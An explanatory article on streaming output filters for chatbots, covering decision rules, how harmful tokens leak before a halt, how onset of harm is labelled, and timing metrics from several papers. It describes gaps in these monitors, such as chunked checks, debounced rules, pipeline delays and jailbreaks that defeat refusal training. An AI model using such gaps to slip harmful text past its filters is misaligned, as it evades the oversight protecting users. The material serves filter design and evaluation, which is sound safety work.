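# Harmful content leaked before a streaming filter halts generation

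## How a streaming filter stops an answer, and where text escapes

Most chatbots display an answer while the language model is still producing it. Many also run a streaming filter, a second program (often a smaller language model) that scores the answer as it grows and cuts it off when the scores indicate dangerous content. The user keeps the text that has already arrived, and some of it may be harmful. The amount of harmful text that reaches the user this way is the exposure.

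A language model writes one token at a time. A token is often a short word and sometimes a fragment of a longer one, and English averages roughly four tokens for every three words. The model uses the request and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. At token 50, token 200 does not yet exist, so no filter can check it. Streaming means sending tokens to the user as the model produces them. NVIDIA's developer guide *Stream Smarter and Safer* attributes the appeal of streaming to a shorter "time to first token", the wait between sending a request and seeing the start of a reply. The later tokens arrive at about the same pace with or without streaming. At 50 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds, and without streaming the user would see nothing until the end.

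Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a jailbreak can defeat that training by phrasing or staging a request so that the model answers anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain such as chemical weapons. In their automated test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts with only its refusal training and 95% with filters on both requests and answers. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that filtering requests alone leaves gaps, because a conversation can escalate slowly and a harmless-looking question can draw an answer that turns dangerous several paragraphs in.

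The filter is a classifier, a program that gives text a score, usually between 0 and 1, as an estimated probability of harm. Operators choose a threshold, say 0.7, and treat scores at or above it as a sign of harm. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, where the filter stops an answer that would have stayed harmless, while raising it causes more misses, where the filter never stops a harmful answer.

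### Checking the finished answer, or checking during generation

Suppose a recipe for sponge cake were forbidden content. The older way to catch it is to score the completed answer once. Operators can stream the text and withdraw it after a bad verdict, when the user has already received the whole recipe, or they can hold the text until the verdict is in and give up streaming. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call this single check full detection and call checks made during generation partial detection.

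*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole-answer and token-level filters by when they run. For an answer of T tokens, a whole-answer filter runs once, at token T, and a token-level filter runs T times. SentGuard's own filter runs at the end of each sentence. Frequent checks can stop an answer earlier, but the early checks have very little text to judge. An opening like "To make this cake, you would first need" may lead into a refusal, general remarks on baking or the full recipe. A filter that stops there will interrupt many harmless answers, but one that waits until it is certain will let the recipe through.

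A classifier trained only on complete answers performs poorly on partial ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to judge whole answers, then ran it on progressively longer pieces of answers. Its rate of wrongly flagging harmless answers rose from about 7% on whole answers to about 37% on the pieces. It still caught 98% of the harmful answers, so false alarms were the more obvious fault in this test, although Li and colleagues had argued that such a classifier tends to stop answers too late. A model of the same size that they trained with labels on individual tokens reduced false alarms to about 2%.

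### One stop, step by step

The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues describe is a convenient example because its rule is very simple. It is called a constitutional classifier because a language model generated its training examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. The classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model with an added linear "value head", which converts the model's internal state after each token into a single number.

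Each training example is a sequence of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the full sequence is harmful and 0 if not. For each T′ from 1 to T, the classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_T′), the probability that the full sequence is harmful given its first T′ tokens. Training penalises the gap between this estimate and the label at every position. So the score at token 30 predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on its first 30 tokens.

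Suppose the guarded model has started on the forbidden recipe and produces the token "flour". The classifier processes only that token, reusing its stored computations for the earlier ones, and the value head returns a score of 0.42. With a threshold of 0.7 (all these numbers are invented), the stream continues. The next two tokens raise the score to 0.55 and then 0.74. At that point the decision rule, which uses the scores to determine when to stop, flags the output, and the system blocks it and closes the stream. The halt is when text stops reaching the user, which may be a little after the flag.

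No later token can reverse the stop, even if the sentence was about to turn into a refusal. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by using the highest score so far as the prediction:

p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_T′) = max over τ ≤ T′ of σ(z(t₁ … t_τ)),

where z is the raw output of the value head and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. One high score anywhere settles the matter in use, so it settles the matter in training as well. The difficulty is that only the highest-scoring token then contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. They therefore began with the plain score at each position and shifted the weight gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

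When Anthropic's filters interrupt a stream from Claude 4 or later models, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal". The sample response in Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* contains both that stop reason and some ordinary text, "Hello..", so the interruption does not remove text already in the reply.

### Rules for turning scores into a stop

Stopping at the first score at or above the threshold gives the earliest possible flag, but this rule is also the most exposed to a stray high score on a harmless word. Li and colleagues generalise it to delay-k, where the filter stops the answer once a total of k tokens, anywhere in the answer, have scored above the threshold. As they raised k, precision (the share of stopped answers that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers that the filter stopped) fell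 from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where wrongful interruptions annoy people.

A filter that stops an answer after a fixed total of high scores is more likely to stop a harmless answer the longer it runs. Suppose one token in a thousand gets a high score by mistake, independently of the others. A harmless answer of 3,000 tokens then collects three such scores on average, so a filter that stops at three in total would stop it more often than not. The expected number of neighbouring pairs is only 0.003, so a filter that requires two high scores in a row would rarely stop it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls this requirement "debouncing". The Qwen3Guard streaming filter flags an answer at token i only if tokens i and i − 1 both look unsafe or controversial. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026)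 also uses a debounced rule. The real benefit must be smaller than this arithmetic implies, because neighbouring scores are based on nearly identical text and tend to be wrong together.

A filter that waits for several high scores in a row can miss a very short answer. Lenin and colleagues required their English filter to be able to fire on a harmful answer of one to three tokens, so it fires on either one score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. The first condition is meant to catch blunt, immediate compliance, and the second is meant to catch gradual drift. Their multilingual filter instead needs three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, and they acknowledge that it cannot stop an answer shorter than three tokens. They also warn that benchmarks tend to hide this weakness because very short harmful answers are rare in most test sets.

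Take an invented run of scores over seven tokens: 0.10, 0.80, 0.20, 0.98, 0.30, 0.75, 0.80.

| Decision rule | Condition | Flag at token |
|---|---|---|
| Single crossing | one score of 0.70 or more | 2 |
| One very high score or a short run | one score of 0.975 or more, or two in a row of 0.70 or more | 4 |
| Three in total | three scores of 0.70 or more so far | 6 |
| Two in a row | two neighbouring scores of 0.70 or more | 7 |

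If the harm began at token 4, the single crossing at token 2 was a chance spike in an answer that should have been stopped anyway.

Averaging is another way to smooth out spikes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's successor design, adds a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little compute. Its raw scores are averaged over 16 tokens in training and with a running average in use. Averaging also delays the response. With a plain 16-token window, if the raw score jumped from −4 to +4 in one step, the average would take eight tokens to reach zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half. In the production system, a high average sends the exchange to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted mix of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

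### Four places where text escapes

Some text escapes because the evidence has not yet built up. Two answers can share their first 40 tokens, and only one goes on to give a harmful recipe. Cunningham and colleagues note that standard training on such a pair pushes the score towards 0.5 over the shared opening, although the opening is harmless in both. They changed the training so the score can stay low until the harmful part appears. This helps avoid false alarms, but the first few harmful tokens may get through before the score rises enough to stop the answer.

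The decision rule then adds further delay. A rule that requires two high scores in a row delays the stop by at least one token after the first high score. A rule that requires ten in total delays it by at least nine, and probably more in the filter that Li and colleagues built, because its training labels mark only nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful. Words like "the" and "of" reach the user without adding to the count.

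Many filters check only at intervals. NVIDIA describes chunks of 128 to 256 tokens for NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. By default, the toolkit carries over 50 earlier tokens as context. Larger chunks give the filter more text to judge but delay the check. Checking at intervals also saves computation when the filter has to reprocess the whole answer each time. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* simulated such a filter with a check every 32 tokens, and its computing time rose far more steeply with answer length than that of a filter that processes each token once.

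Finally, tokens can still reach the user after the flag. Lenin and colleagues define the flag as the first token position at which the rule holds, so anything the user receives while the filter computes the deciding score arrives after the flag. Their filter scores one token while the model generates the next, which adds no delay as long as the filter keeps pace. On one H100 processor serving 64 answers at once, they measured 2,705 tokens a second, or about 42 per answer. A model writing 50 tokens a second would outpace that, so either the display slows down to match or unscored text accumulates, reaching about 77 tokens after ten seconds. Software faults can also let text through. During Anthropic's red teaming, an implementation error released up to 128 tokens after a flag.

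The detection delay, from the start of the harm to the flag, and the pipeline delay, from the flag to the halt, both let text through. In one example, a filter checks every 50 tokens, the user sees 50 tokens a second, and each check takes 0.4 seconds. If the harm begins with the first token of a chunk, all 50 of the chunk's tokens are on the screen when the check begins, and another 0.4 × 50 = 20 appear during the check. The user has 70 harmful tokens when the stream closes, 50 from the detection delay and 20 from the pipeline delay. That is about 50 words, enough for a cake's list of ingredients. A hold-back buffer, which keeps the newest tokens from the user until the filter has checked them, would reduce this number but slow the display.

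The figure of 70 tokens assumes that one check is enough. If the rule needs two bad chunks in a row, the figure rises to 120. If harm begins with the last token of a chunk and the filter catches it at that check, the user receives 1 + 20 = 21 tokens. But one harmful token seldom gives a filter much evidence, and if the filter misses it and catches the next chunk, the user receives 1 + 50 + 20 = 71.

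NVIDIA's sample configuration uses chunks of 200 tokens and turns on "stream_first", which sends tokens to the user before any check. At the same speeds, the sum becomes 200 + 20 = 220 tokens. The guide warns that objectionable text may already have reached the user by the time the block arrives, and it leaves the application to handle that. Elsewhere it says that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial answers, which cannot be true while this setting is on.

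## The point at which an answer becomes harmful

In the examples of 70 and 220 leaked tokens, the token where the harm began was given. In a real answer, someone has to choose that token, and two careful readers may choose tokens a sentence apart. Detection delay and exposure are both measured from that token, so any error in placing it affects both.

Lenin and colleagues call this starting point the onset. They define it as the first character of the earliest span that makes an answer unsafe under its policy, and a token that straddles that character counts as harmful. In symbols, let H(t) be 1 if the first t tokens of an answer are already harmful, given the question, and 0 if they are not. Then

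onset = min { t : H(t) = 1 },

and a harmless answer has no onset. The position depends on the policy: a rule against complete cake recipes puts the onset later than a rule against naming any quantity. It also depends on the question, because "bake it for 25 minutes" is harmless if "it" is a potato.

Lenin and colleagues label every token from the onset onwards as harmful, even if the answer later turns to something harmless. That makes sense for a filter that should already have stopped the answer, but it can overstate how much harmful text the user sees when the filter fails to stop it. In Li and colleagues' dataset, which labels each word separately, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in harmful answers to harmful questions count as harmful.

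### Harmful already, or likely to become harmful

H(t) describes only the text written so far. HaloGuard 2.0, the filter that Lenin and colleagues built, estimates whether that text is harmful. Other filters, such as the constitutional classifier described earlier, forecast how the answer will end. To combine the two approaches, Li and colleagues trained their filter on whole-answer labels as well as word labels, so that its score for each token would take the likely continuation into account.

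H and the forecast differ after the ambiguous opening "To make this cake, you would first need". H is 0 at that point, however the answer continues. If the procedure follows, the onset comes later, at the first forbidden detail. The forecast might already be 0.6, if six in ten answers with that opening go on to give the recipe. A filter that stops at this point leaks nothing, but 40 of every 100 stops are false alarms. The detection delay looks excellent because it is negative for the other 60 answers and the calculation leaves out the 40 harmless ones.

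### Refusals, long introductions and harm in combination

Some answers refuse and then comply. Lenin and colleagues label such an answer unsafe despite the refusal and place the onset of harm where the procedure begins. Li and colleagues place it earlier. Their instructions to the labelling model include a sample sentence, labelled as harmful, that only announces detailed steps. The two rules therefore place the onset one sentence apart in one of the most common patterns. Lenin and colleagues are not entirely settled on this, since they also say that a line like "Sure, here is the recipe" may or may not be harmful, depending on the question.

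The onset of harm is easy to define when an answer begins with a long harmless introduction. If 300 tokens of baking history come before a harmful recipe, the onset is token 301, and the filter should not trigger before then.

Steps that are harmful only in combination are the hardest case. Suppose the policy forbids only the complete recipe, and an answer lists the ingredients, explains how to whisk the eggs and then gives the oven temperature. No single sentence breaks the rule, so H becomes 1 at the sentence that completes the set. Everything before that sentence counts as harmless, but the user still has it, so an exposure of ten tokens could mean the user has the entire recipe.

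Even careful readers sometimes disagree about where an answer becomes harmful. Lenin and colleagues accept that the line between analysis and a usable procedure is sometimes contested, and they excluded answers from training when two judging models disagreed. This keeps the labels cleaner, but it means the filter isn't trained on the answers where the onset of harm is hardest to place.

### How datasets mark the onset

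Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 question-and-answer pairs with a label on every word. They took answers from an existing dataset and added more from a model without safety training. They labelled the new answers by a majority vote of three moderation services. A language model then split each answer into sentences and marked the harmful ones. The researchers discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole answer. In each remaining harmful sentence, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, reasoning that these words indicate harmful intent better than words like "of" and "with".

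Li and colleagues had first tried two other methods. One marked a token if a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it gave the token very different probabilities. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the answer became harmless, and marked the deleted words. Li and colleagues read the results and found neither method reasonable. They also trained a small filter on each set of labels. The filter trained on the part-of-speech labels reached a macro F1 of 97.9, against 92.8 for deletion and 89.9 for the probability gap. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over the harmless and harmful classes. These scores measure whether the filter classified whole answers correctly, so they do not show that the labels start in the right place.

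The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team, makes two criticisms of FineHarm. The team inspected the labels by hand and found substantial noise, but gives no error rate with that claim. It also argues that harm often arises from the combination of words and their context, so a single token has no stable label of its own. The team has a rival benchmark to promote, but the second criticism follows from how FineHarm was built, since every noun in a harmful sentence is labeled harmful, whatever it contributes to the harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may miss more complex aspects of meaning.

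To find where a harmful answer becomes harmful, Qwen3Guard's developers cut it after every token, had several language models complete it, and had a classifier judge the completions. A position became a candidate if at least 85% of its completions were unsafe or controversial. This test predicts what will follow and can overpredict harm, because language models sometimes drift into harmful text whatever the last token was. So a larger model also judged the text up to that point, under instructions not to guess what came next. The developers marked the first token that met both criteria as the onset. The *SingProbe Technical Report* objects to the amount of computation this method requires. With ten completions per position, a 500-token answer would need 5,000 completions and as many judgements.

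For SingStreamBench, the Sing Team's own benchmark, a language model, Kimi-K2.6, judges the first sentence of an answer, then the first two together, then the first three, and stops at the first prefix it labels unsafe. The onset is the start of the newest sentence in that prefix. This method can handle steps that are harmful only together, because the model is always given the whole answer so far. However, it can only place the onset at the start of a sentence. If the forbidden detail is the last word of a 25-token sentence, the recorded onset is about 24 tokens early, and a filter that flags the detail as soon as it is generated appears to be 24 tokens late.

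For the first of their two training sets, Lenin and colleagues had a judging model quote the first unsafe span of an answer, then located the quotation in the answer. For the second, they generated a harmless opening and a harmful continuation separately and treated the join as the onset of harm. They knew exactly where the join was, but the harm may start a few words later if the continuation opens with a harmless phrase. An independent judge checked each answer's safe or unsafe label.

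An invented answer shows how far these rules can differ: "I can't share this recipe. Sponge cake is an old favourite. Still, the full recipe follows. Beat four eggs with 120 grams of sugar." In this example, each word or number counts as one token, and a filter flags the answer at token 24, "sugar".

| Labelling method | Likely onset in this answer | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| FineHarm: content words in harmful sentences | token 14, "full", since the sentence announces the steps | 10 |
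| SingStreamBench: growing sentence prefixes | token 17, "Beat", the start of the first unsafe sentence | 7 |
| HaloGuard 2.0: onset fixed by construction | token 17, if the harmful piece starts there | 7 |
| Qwen3Guard: sampled continuations plus a judge | token 19, "eggs", if the judge waits for an ingredient | 5 |

The filter behaves the same way in every row, yet its delay is twice as long in the first row as in the last. Longer sentences would widen the gap. Delays from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers mark onsets the same way.

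### Filters that judge the question

A bigger problem is that most harmful answers in existing datasets are harmful almost from the start. Lenin and colleagues found that 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers in their first training set (97.8%) were harmful from the first token. They explain that when a model complies, it tends to start answering immediately.

On data like this, a filter can score well on detection delay without reading the answer. If it flags the first token of every answer to a harmful-sounding question, its delay is zero on 97.8% of the harmful answers. It will also stop refusals and harmless explanations, but those mistakes don't affect the score, because delay is measured only on harmful answers.

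Li and colleagues argue that FineHarm avoids this kind of shortcut because its harmful words are spread roughly evenly across answers. But they would also be spread evenly if every answer were harmful from start to finish. The relevant figure is the position of the first harmful word in each answer.

Lenin and colleagues made 332 matched pairs to test whether their own filter had learned the shortcut. Each pair has one question and two answers, one that becomes harmful partway through and one that stays harmless throughout. A filter handles the pair correctly only if it flags the harmful answer and not the harmless one. The base filter, trained only on the first training set, did this in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, so it stopped about 60% of the harmful answers and 46% of the harmless ones. Its median first flag on the harmful answers came 40 tokens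 before the onset, which would be an outstanding result if the filter were judged on delay alone.

The base filter must have used some information from the answers, though much less than from the question. In about 46 pairs, it flagged only the harmful answer, and it never flagged only the harmless one. A filter that used only the question would treat both answers in a pair alike, and random errors would go in both directions. Lenin and colleagues go too far when they take the lack of reversed pairs as proof that the filter's decisions were based on the question, on the grounds that a filter using the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards.

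The scores at the start of answers provide better evidence. In an intermediate version of the filter, 37.4% of false alarms on the standard benchmarks came within the first three tokens. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for harmless answers that the filter went on to flag and 0.24 for those it did not flag. A first token such as "Sure" or "I" gives only a little information about what will follow, so nearly all of that gap must come from the question.

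Lenin and colleagues tried to correct the fault with a second training set of 106,043 answers. In this set, 51.2% of the unsafe answers open with harmless text, compared with 2.2% in the first set. Every harmless answer has a harmful counterpart on the same question, with similar vocabulary and length. In an earlier experiment, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. The false alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the filter began to classify whole topics as safe.

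Matched pairs can also mislead. In an early version of the set, different language models had written the harmless and harmful answers. Training on that version raised the filter's score on the matched-pair test from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of that mismatch to writing style, because the filter could have learned to recognise which model wrote each answer. They then required both answers in a pair to come from the same model.

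The released filter averages the weights of the base filter and the corrected one. This average scores higher on ordinary benchmarks than the corrected filter alone, but its timing is worse. In an earlier round of training, switching from the equal average to the corrected filter alone raised onset recall, which measures how well a filter catches harm that starts mid-answer, from 47.6% to 72.6%. It also lowered macro F1 on the ordinary benchmarks from 81.0 to 76.3. Those benchmarks have only one label per answer, so they don't measure timing.

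All of these results come from HaloGuard's makers, and the matched pairs came from the same process as the second training set. The shared process would favour a corrected filter, but it does not help explain the base filter's poor result, because the base filter was not trained on that set. Lenin and colleagues report no matched-pair score for the version they released.

### Early flags on human-labelled answers

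*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared when filters flag an answer with when people judge that it becomes harmful. Annotators marked the explicitly risky tokens in 300 answers whose unsafe passages were easy to locate, and the first marked token was treated as the onset. Two leading filters, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the 7-billion-parameter filter from Li and colleagues, tended to flag answers before the onset, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to keywords. Their own filter, which monitors selected features inside an existing safety classifier, flagged answers closer to the onset.

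This fits the pattern in the matched pairs, and here people chose the onsets. But Fang and colleagues make a competing filter, and they selected answers with clear boundaries. They also compared the overall distributions of flags and onsets, with positions as fractions of answer length. Two distributions can match even if a filter flags half the answers too early and the rest too late. A gap of 5% is 5 tokens in a 100-token answer and 50 in a 1,000-token one.

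Part of the difference may also come from how the onset of harm was defined. The annotators looked for explicit risky content, while the filter from Li and colleagues learned from labels that can count an announcement of harmful steps as harmful. Its training also encouraged it to anticipate later text, so its makers may have intended some of its early flags. The study did not include harmless answers with the same openings, and therefore cannot show whether the early flags were good predictions or reactions to keywords.

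### Finding harmful answers and finding the harm

SingStreamBench tests for both kinds of mistake. It uses question-and-answer pairs from existing safety datasets, limited to those whose labels three language models unanimously accepted. Variations on these pairs fall into six tiers, numbered 0 to 5.

| Tier | Question | Answer | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | original | follow the answer's label |
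| 1 | harmful | refusal | no flag |
| 2 | original | harmless opening with a harmless continuation | no flag |
| 3 | original | background or a disclaimer, then the harmful answer | flag once the harm starts |
| 4 | original, with background text in front | original harmful answer | flag once the harm starts |
| 5 | one harmful question among harmless ones | harmless text, then the harmful answer | flag once the harm starts |

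A filter that judges only the question will fail on tier 1, where the question is harmful and the answer is a refusal. For tier 2, a language model wrote safe continuations to openings taken from other examples in the benchmark, so a filter that reacts to the opening alone will stop an answer that stays harmless. Tiers 3 and 5 put harmless text before the harm to test whether a filter can wait for the harm and then respond. The core benchmark has 210 manually verified examples, and a larger version has 2,428.

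The Sing Team evaluated filters in two ways. The answer-level measure compares the filter's highest score anywhere in an answer with the answer's label. The token-level measure compares the filter's score at every token with that token's label. Both use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer or token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

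| Filter | SingStreamBench, answer level | SingStreamBench, token level | FineHarm, token level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict mode | 0.962 | 0.868 | 0.955 |
| Plain training, equal weight on every token | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.947 |
| Kelp, reproduced | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.951 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, reproduced | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.955 |

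Kelp, a design from Alibaba, has the highest answer-level score in the table, but its token-level score on SingStreamBench is lower than plain training's. It is very good at recognising harmful answers but comparatively poor at locating the harm in them. On FineHarm the five token-level scores are almost the same, so a developer who tested only on FineHarm would have missed this difference.

The Sing Team made the benchmark and SingProbe, and also built the versions of Kelp and Constitutional Classifiers++ tested against it. The comparison among these three filters and the plainly trained one is reasonably fair because all four share a base model and training data. Qwen3Guard differs in both respects. SingProbe scores slightly higher than the Constitutional Classifiers++ version on the 210-example set, but slightly lower on the larger set, where their token-level scores are 0.929 and 0.934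 respectively.

A token-level AUC of around 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter can reach it without detecting where the harm starts. Suppose a filter gives a score of 1 to every token in a harmful answer and 0 to every token in a harmless one. Its answer-level AUC is 1. If 20% of all harmless tokens come from the openings of harmful answers, the filter ranks harmful tokens above the other 80% and ties them with that 20%, so its token-level AUC is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

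A filter can also have a high token-level score and still detect harm late. Suppose every harmful passage is 400 tokens long, and a filter gives a score of 0 to all harmless text and to the first 20 harmful tokens, then 1 to the remaining 380. Its token-level AUC is 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.975, higher than any token-level score in the table, even though it lets 20 harmful tokens through every time.

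## How late the filter acts

A filter can have a high token-level AUC and still stop generation late, so developers also measure its timing directly. They use several measures, and the same filter can look quick on one and slow on another.

### Seven measurements of one stop

A hypothetical answer would run to 400 tokens if nothing stopped it, in 16 sentences of 25 tokens each. The harmful content begins at token 120, in the fifth sentence. One filter flags the answer at token 150, the end of the sixth sentence, and 20 more tokens reach the user before generation halts. A second filter flags the same answer at token 100, before any harmful content appears, and also lets 20 more tokens through.

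In the table, o is the onset, f is the flag, T is the length the answer would have had, h is the last token that reaches the user, and s(f) is the number of the sentence that contains the flag.

| Measure | Formula | Flag at 150 | Flag at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | f − o | 30 tokens | −20 tokens |
| Relative position | f / T | 37.5% | 25% |
| Exact hit | is f in the sentence that contains o? | no | no |
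| Detection within K sentences | is s(f) ≤ K? | yes, if K is 6 or more | yes, if K is 4 or more |
| First detected sentence | s(f), averaged over answers | 6 | 4 |
| Tokens saved | T − f | 250 | 300 |
| Exposure | max(0, h − o + 1) | 51 tokens | 1 token |

The filter that fires at token 100 scores better in every row except the exact hit, where both filters fail. But the token-100 filter had no harmful text to detect.

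Detection delay is the most direct of these measures, but it is counted from the onset of harmful content, which different labelling methods place at different points. Average delay can also be misleading, because early flags cancel out late ones.

Developers can compute relative position without knowing where the harm starts, so they can use it on any dataset that has one label per answer. In this answer, however, the harm starts at token 120 of 400, so a filter that waits for it cannot score below 30%, and any lower score means that the filter fired early. The score also depends on text that the user never sees. If the model had been set to continue to 1,000 tokens, the same flag at token 150 would score 15%, although the user would have received the same words.

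The exact-hit rate is the share of harmful answers in which the first flagged token falls inside the sentence where the harm begins. A flag in an earlier sentence doesn't count as a hit. But a flag five tokens late counts the same as one 200 tokens late, and a long sentence is easier to hit than a short one. If the fifth sentence in the example had run to token 155, the flag at token 150 would have been an exact hit with the same delay of 30 tokens.

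Detection within K sentences and the mean first detected sentence are both metrics from SentGuard, Yu and colleagues' sentence-level filter. Both count from the start of the answer, so neither distinguishes a late flag from harmful content that starts late. The mean also needs a rule for answers that the filter never flags. If it excludes them, a filter that catches only the obvious cases will have a very good average.

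The number of tokens saved measures how much computation the provider avoided, whether or not the text left ungenerated would have been harmful. If the model keeps writing until the halt, the saving in the example falls from 250 tokens to 230.

Exposure is the measure closest to what the user sees. It counts the tokens from the onset to the last one received, with the "+ 1" in the formula to include the onset token. In the example, the user receives tokens 120 to 170, so the exposure is 51 tokens. If the filter never acts, h equals T and the exposure is 281. Like Lenin and colleagues' labels, the formula treats everything after the onset as harmful.

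The way text is displayed also affects exposure. SentGuard's hold-back buffer works in whole sentences. With this buffer, a flag at token 150 would leave the user with the first five sentences, or 125 tokens, six of them harmful. The detection delay is still 30 tokens, but the exposure falls from 51 to 6. Readers therefore need to know how the text reaches the screen to work out exposure from a paper's reported delay.

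Exposure, like most of the other measures, improves when a filter stops too soon, so a timing figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, preferably one measured on harmless answers that resemble the harmful ones.

### Figures that count from the start of the answer

Most published timing results do not measure from the onset of the harmful content. SCM, a streaming content monitor built by Li and colleagues, stopped harmful answers after an average of 18% of their tokens. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The 7-billion-parameter version missed 2.8% of harmful answers and had a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

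Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is roughly 75 words, or 100 tokens. A recipe that begins at once could give its full list of ingredients and a step or two in that space. Whether the user gets that much depends on where the harm starts, which the 18% figure doesn't take into account. A delay counted from the first harmful word would be more useful, and FineHarm's word labels would make it possible to measure.

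*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, describes a filter that reads the internal activations of the model it guards. The group replayed the filter's scores over existing answers and recorded the first token at which a score crossed the threshold. Among the unsafe answers that the filter detected, 86.3% were first flagged within the first 10% of tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%.

The 86.3% figure covers only the unsafe answers that the filter detected. Suppose the filter had caught 80% of all unsafe answers. Then 86.3% of those would be 69% of the total, and the remaining 31% would include both the slow detections and the misses. The figure also doesn't show where in each answer the harmful content begins. If most of the harmful answers in these benchmarks are harmful from the first token, as Lenin and colleagues found in their own training data, a good filter would flag nearly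 all of them in the first tenth.

PGuard's false-alarm tests scored the answer once every ten tokens, whereas the timing test scored it at every token. In the false-alarm tests, PGuard's variants flagged an average of 2.3% to 2.8% of answers in harmless everyday exchanges, and 4.2% to 7.1% of harmless answers chosen to look suspicious. A rule that fires on a single high score has about ten times as many chances to misfire when it checks every token, so the false-alarm rate for the setup that produced the 86.3% is probably higher. Scoring only every tenth token, however, can delay each flag by up to nine tokens.

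Yu and colleagues report that, averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. The mean first detected sentence was 1.72. Results varied widely across benchmarks. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard caught 96.4% of unsafe answers in the first sentence but flagged 15.2% of safe ones. On WildGuardTest, it caught 88.7% within two sentences and flagged 4.5% of safe answers.

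SentGuard's results also show how much relative position depends on answer length. It flagged unsafe answers after 26.7% of their tokens on BeaverTails and 4.7% on WildGuardTest, saving 64 and 451 tokens respectively. These figures suggest average answer lengths of about 87 and 473 tokens, which would put the flag at about 23 tokens on BeaverTails and 22 on WildGuardTest. The same estimate gives between 16 and 21 tokens on the other three benchmarks. SentGuard therefore seems to have fired after a similar amount of text on all five, though the estimate is rough because it treats an average of percentages as a percentage of the average length.

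In the answers that Yu and colleagues used to test speed, a "sentence" was a chunk of about ten tokens, so two of these chunks, or about 20 tokens, are often one ordinary English sentence. Either the harm in these benchmarks starts almost at once or SentGuard flags it before it appears, and counting from the start of the answer cannot show which.

Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, StreamSafe, includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. SentGuard flagged 55% of the unsafe responses in the first sentence, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. By the sixth sentence, SentGuard had flagged nearly 100% and GPT-5.5 had flagged 89%. The general-purpose models may have been slow to detect harm that was already there, or they may have been right not to flag it earlier, since neither was trained on these labels. StreamSafe records the earliest sentence where unsafe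 evidence appears, so measuring the delay from that sentence could distinguish the two explanations.

Early detection in the same table sometimes comes with many false alarms. LlamaGuard3-8B, a filter designed to judge whole answers, caught 74.8% of StreamSafe's unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 36.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. But it also flagged 59.4% of the safe answers, compared with 12.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Ranking the two filters by speed alone would put LlamaGuard3-8B first despite its false alarms.

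SCM's 18%, PGuard's 86.3% and SentGuard's 90.5% cannot be ranked because they measure different things on different sets of answers. SCM's figure is an average share of the answer, PGuard's is a share of successful detections, and SentGuard's is a share of all unsafe answers, counted in sentences. Converting any of them into a detection delay would require knowing where the harmful content begins in each answer.

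### Figures that count from the onset

To test timing, Qwen3Guard's developers had people mark the earliest sentence in which an answer became unsafe or controversial. They chose sentences because annotators seldom agree on single tokens, and they discarded answers on which the annotators were inconsistent. This left 813 ordinary answers and 569 that also contained the model's reasoning.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an exact-hit rate of nearly 86% on the 813 ordinary answers, using the rule that requires two suspicious tokens in a row. In roughly one answer in seven, the first flag was in the wrong sentence or never came. The rate gives little information about how late the delayed flags were, and the report gives no false-alarm rate alongside it. The discarded answers were probably among those in which the start of the harmful content was hardest to locate.

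Answers with reasoning were harder because reasoning text is informal and often considers a harmful idea before rejecting it or acting on it. For these answers, the developers used a different measure and found that the filter detected unsafe content "within the first 128 tokens" in about 66.8% of cases. The phrase could mean 128 tokens from the start of the output or from the labelled sentence. In the second case, about a third of the answers involved a long delay, an early flag or a miss. The result isn't directly comparable with the 86% under either reading, because 128 tokens is several sentences.

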